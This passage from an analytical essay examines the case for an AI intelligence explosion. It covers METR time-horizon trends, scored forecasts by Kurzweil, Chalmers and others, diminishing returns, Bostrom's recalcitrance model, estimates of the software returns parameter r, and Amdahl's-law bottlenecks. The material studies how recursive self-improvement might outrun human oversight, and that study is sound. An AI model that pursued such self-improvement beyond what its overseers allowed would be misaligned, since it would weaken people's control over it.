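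For 1975 the formula gives 3.6 billion people, below the true figure of about 4 billion, and for 1990 it gives 5.0 billion, still slightly too low. Anyone who checked it in its first thirty years would have had good reason to trust it. By 2000 it was too high by about 12 percent, and for 2020 it gives 27 billion, more than three times the actual number. In the meantime, people in most countries had started to have fewer children.

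The formula worked as long as a larger population also grew at a higher percentage rate, and it failed once that stopped being true. A proponent can fairly reply that families had reasons to stop at two children, while AI companies have shown little sign of wanting fewer chips. But that reply relies on the causes of the growth and no longer on the curve.

### Whether computing power buys intelligence

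Even if computing power keeps growing exponentially, intelligence may not. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that compared computing power with results in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In every field, exponentially more computing power had brought roughly linear improvement. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but Thorstad sees no comparable rise in intelligence. He challenges proponents to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible one.

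Some of Thorstad's examples depend on the scale used to measure progress. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, a 400-point lead means that the stronger player's expected score is ten times the weaker player's, and an 800-point lead means it is a hundred times. A program that gains 400 points every few years is improving linearly in points but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Weather forecasting supports him better, because a small error in today's measurements grows rapidly in the calculation, and each extra day of useful forecast is hard to gain on any scale.

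A year later, researchers at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, offered a measure of the kind he had asked for. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they estimated how its chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though it usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

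Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the horizon multiplies by about 3.6, 7 and 17 each year.

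This meets Thorstad's challenge as he worded it, because task length is a measure of performance and has grown exponentially for years, but it doesn't refute everything he said about computing power. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, slightly faster than the long-run growth of the horizon. So each extra unit of computing may still have improved performance a little less than the one before, although far more than in the fields Thompson and colleagues surveyed. Since 2023 the horizon has grown faster than that, driven by better training methods as well as more computing.

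Thorstad could also answer that hours are a convenient choice of unit. METR's method assumes that the difficulty of a task for an AI rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a person, so exponential growth in hours is linear growth in difficulty. This is the old ambiguity about measuring intelligence, but here there is a good reason to prefer hours. Employers pay for hours of work rather than units of difficulty, and a machine that can do a week's project is worth far more than one that can do an afternoon's.

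### How far to trust the measure

The trend's weaknesses matter a good deal because it is now famous enough to influence what it measures. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart to Moore's law and reports that AI companies compete for higher scores and that investors study the chart closely.

The latest values are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved so many of the hardest tasks that METR had little evidence of where it would fail. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. People had been timed on few of the longest tasks, and METR had to estimate how long the rest would take them.

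Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the time horizons more than the doubling time. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that plausible errors in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every version. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, because it would then underestimate how long those tasks take an ordinary expert. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether this had happened.

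A separate measure supports the trend but shows that the exact hours mean little. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses different machine learning tasks, and a language model estimates how long each would take a person. Its horizons doubled about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. But it gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, three times METR's estimate.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI models, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024, when models were moving through the easier range, less impressive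 and the later progress more so. On Lee's figures, the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and then every three or four months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, even though the steps had become harder.

METR found that an exponential fitted its data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, so there was no sign of growth heading to infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because tiny differences in early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is reasonable, but the data couldn't reveal even a fairly close ceiling. METR's best estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, with a range of 107 to 161. If growth followed an S-curve and had reached a tenth of its ceiling, a doubling time that was once 131 days would now be 146, well inside that range.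 *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing they spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success, and that share can't keep rising forever.

The most serious criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. Each is self-contained and has an answer that a computer can check. Lee points out that real jobs involve other people, unclear goals and results that colleagues disagree about. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond METR's own tasks to fields such as self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends. But the horizons differed a great deal between fields, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

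Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside AI companies contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports him on the length of tasks AI can complete. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded on an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This implies a time horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time) of a few hours at most. Eight months earlier, METR had estimated one model's horizon at 12 hours.

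The same data support Naam less on growth. In March 2026 OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23 percent of tasks that took two to four hours. By October they succeeded on 35 percent of tasks that took four to eight hours. The length of task they could handle had therefore at least doubled in seven months, which is as fast as METR's long-run trend. Naam is right that this falls short of the steepest extrapolations, especially at the 80 percent success rate he demands. In October the agents were roughly where METR's chart had put GPT-5 in August 2025. That is a reason to shift the chart's dates later by a little over a year, but a weak reason to expect progress to stop.

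METR itself added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

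### Scoring the dated predictions

Forecasts can underestimate AI progress as well as overestimate it, even over a few months. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software had been much too conservative.

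| Who and when | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years; a surprise if it came after 2030 | 2023 passed without superhuman AI; 2030 is still open |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | A supercomputer with the raw power of a human brain by 2010 | Two or three years late |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | The same power for $1,000 around 2023 | Missed by a factor of at least 30 |
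| Kurzweil, 2001 | Computers that read on their own and understand what they read, in the 2010s | Slightly late |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Devices in the 2020s that make almost any product from cheap raw materials | No sign of them |
| Kurzweil, in several books | Human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045 | Open |
| Walsh, 2016 | Superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, without runaway growth | Open; looks late for mathematics |
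| Chalmers, 2019 | No general human-level AI within twenty years | Open; looks doubtful |

Kurzweil missed on hardware, although computing was the trend he had measured best. He put the brain at 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in every connection, or 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In late 2022 NVIDIA's top consumer graphics card cost about $1,600, close to $1,000 in 2001 dollars. It performed about 8 × 10^13 standard calculations per second, 240 times too slow to match his figure for the brain. Using the less precise arithmetic that suits neural networks, it was still about 30 times too slow. Those gaps would take five to eight years to close at one doubling a year, or ten to sixteen at Moore's pace of one every two years.

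Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI looks far more plausible now than it did to most of his critics. That is to his credit as a forecaster, but it supports his method less than it seems to. He thought the most compelling way to build intelligent software was to copy the brain's design, eventually by sending tiny robots through its blood vessels to scan it. Companies instead trained neural networks on huge amounts of text, in data centers that cost billions of dollars. Kurzweil had also suggested training neural networks and letting them read the world's literature, so he wasn't entirely wrong about the route. But brain-scale computing for $1,000 turned out to be unnecessary. Even if 2029 proves nearly right, it will be poor evidence for his next date, because his reasoning was partly wrong.

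In 2021 Modis tested the law of accelerating returns by counting milestones. He argued that if they had kept arriving on the exponential trend, the previous twenty years should have brought five as important as the internet, nuclear energy, the transistor or the discovery of DNA's structure, but he found none. His count is a fair test of Kurzweil's chart, which relied on the same kind of list, but both depend on who chooses the milestones. Someone else might have counted the smartphone, gene editing or deep learning, and people often take decades to agree on what mattered. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and a list made now would probably include it or the models behind it.

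In the 2019 debate that Brockman transcribed, Chalmers thought that AI was not "anywhere near general human intelligence" and would not get there within twenty years, though it might this century. He also expected AI to transform everything within 200 years. Only seven of the twenty years have passed, so he could still be right, but few people who have watched the time horizon grow would now be as confident. Dennett predicted that people would never see conscious AI. Test scores can't settle that, because a machine could prove theorems without being conscious.

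AI has most clearly exceeded the cautious forecasts in mathematics. Rodriguez mentions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in 2026 AI helped settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years. The problem was the Jacobian conjecture, which holds that if a function built from polynomials changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, another polynomial function can always reverse it. The AI's counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions.

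Walsh had expected superhuman AI no earlier than about 2046. Settling an old conjecture doesn't make a machine superhuman in general, and AI has improved fastest at tasks like finding a counterexample, which anyone can check by calculation. Still, the result is original, and generations of experts had failed to find it. Critics have a better case that machines remain poor at deciding what is worth doing, as METR's failed test designs suggest, and no trend line for that ability is long enough to extrapolate. The abilities to solve problems and to choose them may also affect each other, since AI already speeds up the research that produces better AI.

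### What researchers expect

Hofstadter, who had criticized Kurzweil's curves, changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people after seeing what language models could do. For decades he had argued that human thought was too subtle for the methods of mainstream AI. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that recent language models had upset some of his deepest beliefs and that he now feared AI would soon eclipse humanity. He had still been right about the knee, and the curves had been a bad argument.

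Surveys show a similar shift among AI researchers. Thorstad cites two from the 2010s. The median respondent to a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 40 years and a 90 percent chance within 100. The median top-cited researcher surveyed by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom gave it a 50 percent chance by 2050.

In a survey published in 2017, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Of those who answered, 12 percent thought it quite likely, 17 percent likely, 21 percent about even, 24 percent unlikely and 26 percent quite unlikely. Half of the respondents therefore gave the argument at least a roughly even chance, which is evidence against the idea that only outsiders take it seriously. But only 29 percent thought it more likely right than wrong. Respondents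 also expected it to take more than thirty years for machines to routinely find and prove theorems fit for the best mathematics journals.

Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey in late 2023, with 2,778 researchers. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. Thirteen years is a large change for one year, and it came after ChatGPT but before AI began to settle famous open problems.

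The researchers' dates also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey, the 50 percent date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but for every *occupation* it was 2116, although an occupation is only a collection of tasks. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the experts' forecast has to explain why the same experts gave a date 69 years later when asked almost the same thing.

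## Diminishing returns to self-improvement

Forecasts that extend past trends in AI are based on progress that people led. In an intelligence explosion, machines would do the research, and each gain would help them make the next. Whether growth would then keep accelerating depends on how quickly further gains become harder to find.

### Gains that keep halving

Suppose a machine with an intelligence of 1 builds a successor that is better by 1/2, which builds one that is better by 1/4, and the next gain is 1/8. The total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, never passes 2. Walsh uses this kind of series to show that a machine could improve itself infinitely many times without exceeding twice its original intelligence. He thinks AI research has usually gone this way, with easy gains at the start and great difficulty afterward, and that this helps explain why many early researchers were too optimistic.

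McDermott, one of Chalmers's commentators, had already attacked premise 3, the step from AI+ to AI++. He called the argument unsound because increases that get exponentially smaller approach a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition under which a machine belongs to the series only if it exceeds its maker by at least a fixed minimum, δ. The gains therefore can't shrink toward zero.

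This answers McDermott's formal complaint, but defining a series of machines doesn't show that anyone could build them. If the gains shrank, the series would end with the first machine that could not build a successor better by δ, and the argument for premise 3 would fail. So the disagreement is about whether each machine could build a successor that much better than itself.

Critics also have to show how fast returns diminish, not just that they do, because the total of shrinking gains doesn't always approach a limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes every number, although it needs 31 terms to pass 4 and more than 12,000 to pass 10.

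### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers thought the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, which holds that a designer 10 percent more capable can design systems that are at least 10 percent better. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

A modest shortfall would stop the explosion. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. A designer with 1.1 times human ability can improve the design by a factor of only √1.1, or about 1.05. The successive gains are roughly 10, 5 and 2.5 percent, the series Chalmers gave as an example of diminishing returns, and no machine exceeds the human level by more than about 21 percent. Even if each gain were nine-tenths of the one before, the machines would level off at about 2.65 times the human level, far short of a hundredfold gain.

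These figures are based on the assumption that a designer of a given ability can only reach a certain level, however long it works. That fits the wording of the thesis, which is about the best system a designer can build. But researchers also build on earlier discoveries and can often get further by working longer, so diminishing returns may slow progress without stopping it.

Chalmers pointed out that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. So the fact that nothing can improve without limit is no objection. But he still needed a reason to believe that the gains wouldn't shrink over that many generations.

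He supported this with the example of Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science. The difference in design ability between Turing and an average person seems relatively small, he wrote, yet it made the difference "between a computer and nothing of importance". He suggested that a 10 percent gain in ability might therefore lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by much more than 10 percent.

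Thorstad objects that the example comes from a single, favorable moment in the history of computing. Turing worked when the field was new and its easiest discoveries had not yet been made. Critics can accept that returns were high in the 1930s and 1940s and still expect them to fall later, so the example gives little reason to expect a long series of improvements.

He also objects that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they couldn't have designed what he did. Chalmers could avoid this objection by talking only about design ability, but then the example would no longer fit. Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and his achievements suggest that his own design ability was far above average, not slightly above it.

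Both objections seem right, and they leave the thesis with hardly any direct evidence, but they don't show that it is false. At one of Chalmers's talks, in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience showed how much depends on the thesis by imagining a "superteacher", someone trained to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

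The parody copies Good's argument step by step, yet nobody expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers thought it doubtful that people could train a superteacher at all. He also doubted that a teacher who is 10 percent better produces pupils who teach 10 percent better, because the limits of the human brain may shrink the gains. He noted that a defender of the intelligence explosion can argue that AI design is different. This reply has some merit, since a teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain, while an AI designer can change the system's structure, and the next designer can start from a copy of the result. Still, the case for an explosion in AI depends entirely on these differences, because the argument's logical form gives no more reason to expect one in AI than in teaching.

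Chalmers argued that even if returns did diminish, machines might think enormously faster than people while being only a little more intelligent. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He thought such a being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. But much of that project consisted of building factories and producing uranium and plutonium, which faster thinking would not have done.

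### The complexity brake

Some critics expect returns to diminish because the subject gets harder as research advances. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that Kurzweil's timetable would require a massive acceleration in scientists' understanding of the brain. But they expected research to meet a "complexity brake", because the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves added that major breakthroughs come at unpredictable times and sometimes force scientists to reconsider what they thought was settled. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day but expected it to take a very long time.

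Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, *MIT Technology Review*, that they had focused on details and lost sight of the whole. Someone simulating a pancreas, he argued, only has to understand how one cell of each kind works and apply that to the rest, rather than model every part of every cell. He thought the brain also repeats the same patterns many times, because the genome, which holds the instructions for building it, is far too small to specify every connection separately. He estimated that the genome could be compressed to about 50 million bytes, less than many computer programs.

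Kurzweil was right that a brain with trillions of connections doesn't need trillions of separate explanations. But a short set of instructions can still be hard to understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet people studied the game for thousands of years and still missed a lot that they later learned from a machine's play.

Later events weakened the complexity brake argument more than Kurzweil's reply did. Allen and Greaves thought nobody could write the software for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Companies have since trained large neural networks that prove new theorems, though they only partly understand how these networks work. AI progress has therefore avoided the particular obstacle Allen and Greaves described.

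Diminishing returns could still slow AI research. Walsh points out that even exponential improvement in AI systems might not be enough if the problems they have to solve to improve further get harder even faster. He mentions that some people believe theoretical physics has already reached this stage.

### Fishing in a deep pond

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in shallow water and bite at anything. The remaining fish are warier and live deeper, so a catch that once took minutes later takes hours, days or weeks. He reports that many social scientists think nearly all research eventually gets harder in this way. They measure the effect as falling research productivity, which means the same amount of progress takes more and more research.

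His figures come from several fields. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. In agriculture, rich countries increased their research spending by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew 15 percent more slowly. Tougher safety rules probably explain part of the fall for drugs, but they can't explain the same pattern in every field.

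Computer chips are the most relevant case. Thorstad cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which found that research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because the industry increased its research effort about eighteenfold over that period.

Thorstad partly accepts the reply that machines would be better researchers than people. One reason research gets harder is that people have to learn more before they can contribute, and machines can store and use large amounts of knowledge. But he argues that the main cause is that easy discoveries run out. Any sensible researcher makes them first, so a better researcher will also find the later ones harder. Even a small decline in productivity becomes a large one when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

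There is good reason to expect each improvement in AI to require more work than the last, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. That doesn't mean progress will slow down, because in an intelligence explosion each improvement also provides more and better AI researchers. The chip industry, by contrast, had to hire and train its additional researchers. Whether an explosion happens depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than its difficulty.

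### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote this contest as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If the machine does the design work, optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, and with constant recalcitrance its intelligence grows exponentially. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the machine's intelligence, so a machine twice as intelligent needs half as much effort to gain the next unit.

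His model of growth to infinity in 18 months uses this assumption. He supposed that people working with roughly constant effort had been doubling the system's capability every 18 months. His figures follow if the machine then adds effort of its own, which equals the people's effort at the start and grows with its intelligence. With I starting at 1 and time measured in months,

dI/dt = (ln 2 / 18) × I × (1 + I).

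In the last factor, the 1 is the people's effort and the I is the machine's. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, the second 4.7 and the third 2.7. Later doublings keep getting shorter, and I becomes infinite at 18 months.

Bostrom justified his assumption that recalcitrance falls by citing Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that intelligence did not double every 18 months just because hardware improved about that fast, and that the effort behind the hardware improvements rose eighteenfold. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that Bostrom's model would therefore not produce even exponential growth.

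The eighteenfold rise weakens Bostrom's model less than Thorstad suggests, because it applies to the effort needed for each *doubling*, while recalcitrance is the effort needed for each added *unit*. Chips went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so the last doubling added roughly a million times as many transistors as the first, for eighteen times the effort. The effort per added transistor therefore fell enormously. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, Bostrom's model would still produce runaway growth despite the eighteenfold rise. If each doubling of transistors adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, the effort per unit of intelligence rose eighteenfold. Thorstad's criticism therefore depends mainly on his claim that intelligence grew much more slowly than hardware.

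Bostrom also listed ways in which recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, might stay low. For instance, a system that had learned from a small database could improve by reading something like the whole Library of Congress, or a single clever insight about software could take a machine most of the way to superintelligence. Thorstad considers it plausible that a system could improve by reading more, but sees no reason to expect superintelligence from it. He thinks the suggestion of a single insight merely restates the hope for an intelligence explosion. Training on huge amounts of text has since improved AI more than his comment about reading suggests. But developers can't repeat the jump from a little human writing to nearly all of it, so this gain also fits the pattern of diminishing returns.

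### Testing whether growth would speed up

Economists have a more careful way to compare the supply of research with its difficulty. It avoids the problem of measuring intelligence by measuring how much research a fixed stock of computers can do. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies a standard equation for the growth of ideas to this quantity:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ.

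Here A is the efficiency of AI software and E is the research effort that goes into improving it. The number β measures how quickly improvements get harder as A rises. The number λ measures how much more work gets done as effort increases. It is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The returns parameter, r, is λ divided by β.

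Suppose that AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed. Better software then lets the same computers do more research, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting this into the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate and growth becomes hyperbolic. If r is below 1, every improvement lowers the growth rate. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Cotra calls the acceleration "foom" and the slowdown "fizzle".

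When research output is proportional to effort, so that λ is 1, r is simply the number of times that software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the machines also get through twice as much research per month as they did one doubling earlier, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the last.

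At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times the effort of the one before but only 0.89 times as long, so any number of doublings would fit within about nine times the length of the first. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times the effort and about 1.35 times as long, so the eleventh takes about twenty times as long as the first.

| r | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain if the first doubling takes six months |
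|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | About 510 years |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | About 27 years |
| 0.83 | 2.3 times | 1.15 times | About 10 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | About 3 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | Less than 2 years |

Returns diminish in every row, meaning that each doubling takes more effort than the last, but growth still speeds up in the bottom two. So a critic has to show that each doubling takes more than twice the effort of the one before, not just that ideas are getting harder to find.

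In the chip industry, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only a little more than four times, which gives an r of about 5. So r is far above the threshold even in the best-known example of falling research productivity. Chip progress didn't become runaway growth because denser chips do not by themselves produce more chip research, and making them also takes expensive factories. For the US economy as a whole, by contrast, Epoch AI reports that Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32, and its own attempt to reproduce the figure gave about 0.25.

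The threshold also matters less for some versions of the singularity than for others. In the table, an r of 0.83 gives a thousandfold gain in about ten years and an r of 1.2 gives one in about three. Only the higher figure leads to an explosion in the mathematical sense, but Chalmers, who allowed decades, could live with either. A critic who shows that r is slightly below 1 has refuted Bostrom's 18 months and little else. (A thousandfold gain in efficiency means a thousand times as much research from the same computers, which isn't the same as a machine a thousand times as intelligent.)

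The value of r has to fall as software approaches the best that its hardware allows, so growth would not actually become infinite. Whether r is above 1 determines whether growth would speed up for a while, but not how far it could go before r fell below 1.

### What the estimates show

Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program with detailed public records. Whenever its developers improve it, they estimate how much its chess rating has risen. Epoch AI converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have produced the same rise, and measured effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly below the threshold of 1, but the plausible range runs from about 0.5 to 1.1, so r could still be above 1.

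Epoch AI also studied four other kinds of software: computer vision, reinforcement learning, programs that solve logic puzzles (SAT problems), and programs for linear programming, which find the best plan under a set of constraints. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four, but none of the estimates was statistically significant. Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement for each field, which amounts to one data point. It measured effort by counting the authors who published relevant papers, so a student's first paper counted as much as ten years of work by a leading expert.

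Some of these estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The self-improvement loop depends on how much computing it takes to *run* an AI researcher, but the computer vision data measure how much it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a system needs. For these reasons, Epoch AI gives more weight to chess, though AI research is broader than chess and has no such clear score. Epoch AI concludes that an r above 1 is very plausible for software but that the evidence for an explosion driven by software alone isn't strong.

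Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a more confident conclusion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. They expected progress to jump at once, because companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Whether progress kept speeding up after that would depend on r.

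To estimate it, Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of human researchers had grown. Image recognition programs took 15 or 16 months to double in efficiency, and translation programs took 4 to 6 months. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running language models of equal quality halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, although cheaper chips and lower profit margins account for some of that. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months for language models.

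The value of r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. If, for illustration, the research workforce had been doubling every 18 months, software would have doubled three times in each of those periods, and r would be 3. By this reasoning, Eth and Davidson think software has probably improved fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. If so, they argue, fully automated AI research could produce far more capable systems within months.

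However, the calculation attributes all of the progress to researchers, who also had rapidly growing amounts of computing power for their experiments. If computing power accounted for two-thirds of the progress in this example, r would fall from 3 to 1, which is the threshold. Nobody knows computing power's actual share, because the two inputs have grown together.

AI algorithms may also have improved unusually fast. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of algorithms of all kinds, which found that nearly half of the families had hardly improved in efficiency on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency at least once a year. A field that has improved quickly for ten years could still stall. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example applies here too, because an estimate of r from the recent past covers only one stretch of the curve, and an explosion needs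 high returns over a long stretch that nobody has explored.

The published estimates also confirm one another less than they seem to. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, both its analysis and Eth and Davidson's rely heavily on a 2024 paper by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, which is also the source of Epoch AI's figures. A forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland depends less on r because they started from estimates of how long human researchers would take to develop superhuman AI without help from AI. Their method avoids the weak data on returns but relies instead on a judgment about work that nobody has done yet.

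In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the main unknown as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligent a mind becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. He looked for evidence in biology, pointing out that the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size within a few million years, and that the later steps toward human intelligence did not take exponentially longer than the earlier ones. Natural selection can't plan and doesn't get better at finding improvements, so evolution should have slowed sharply if each improvement had been many times harder to find than the last.

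His argument is useful because it doesn't depend on counting researchers or papers. It gives a reason to doubt that intelligence becomes drastically harder to improve somewhere between apes and humans. But selection for intelligence may also have grown stronger over time, as cleverer rivals made cleverness more valuable, and that would hide some of the increase in difficulty. The evidence also ends at the human level, so critics could accept all of it and still expect the difficulty to rise steeply beyond that.

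Historical data of this kind are unlikely to settle the value of r. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the evidence for increasing returns as suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models leave out important features of AI research. It recommends targeted experiments. For example, an AI company could have AI agents spend months improving one training program on a fixed set of computers, and record how much work each doubling of efficiency took. If each doubling took less than twice the work of the one before, r would be above 1 for that program, at least over the range tested.

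## Bottlenecks in computing power, experiments and physical resources

Estimates of the returns parameter assume that research output grows with the number of researchers. But AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests take computers, electricity and time. If testing doesn't speed up along with the thinking, a company with a million automated researchers could get far less than a million researchers' worth of progress.

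### One slow step

Suppose a project takes 100 days. People spend 90 of them thinking and writing code, and 10 waiting for an experiment to run. If machines do the thinking and coding instantly, the project still takes 10 days. That is ten times faster than before, and cleverer machines can't speed it up further while the experiment still takes 10 days.

Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

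overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As s grows without limit, the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 10 when p is 90 percent and 100 when p is 99 percent. Making 90 percent of the work a thousand times faster already gives a speedup of 9.9, so making it a million times faster would add almost nothing.

Thorstad applies the nine-tenths example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues to recursive self-improvement. He argues that a fast and sustained loop requires people or machines to overcome every major bottleneck, and that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion. Amdahl's law alone doesn't show that it would halt. A tenfold speedup would still fit ten years of research into one, which is fast enough for Chalmers's timescale of decades.

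The cap slows progress more when combined with diminishing returns. Without the cap, an r of 1.2 would give runaway growth. Suppose instead that people would need six months to double the efficiency of AI software, and that automated research is ten times faster but can't speed up further. The first doubling takes about 18 days, but each doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort as the one before, so progress slows after an initial burst. Efficiency rises 32-fold in the first 13 months, and the sixth doubling then takes almost 11 months on its own.

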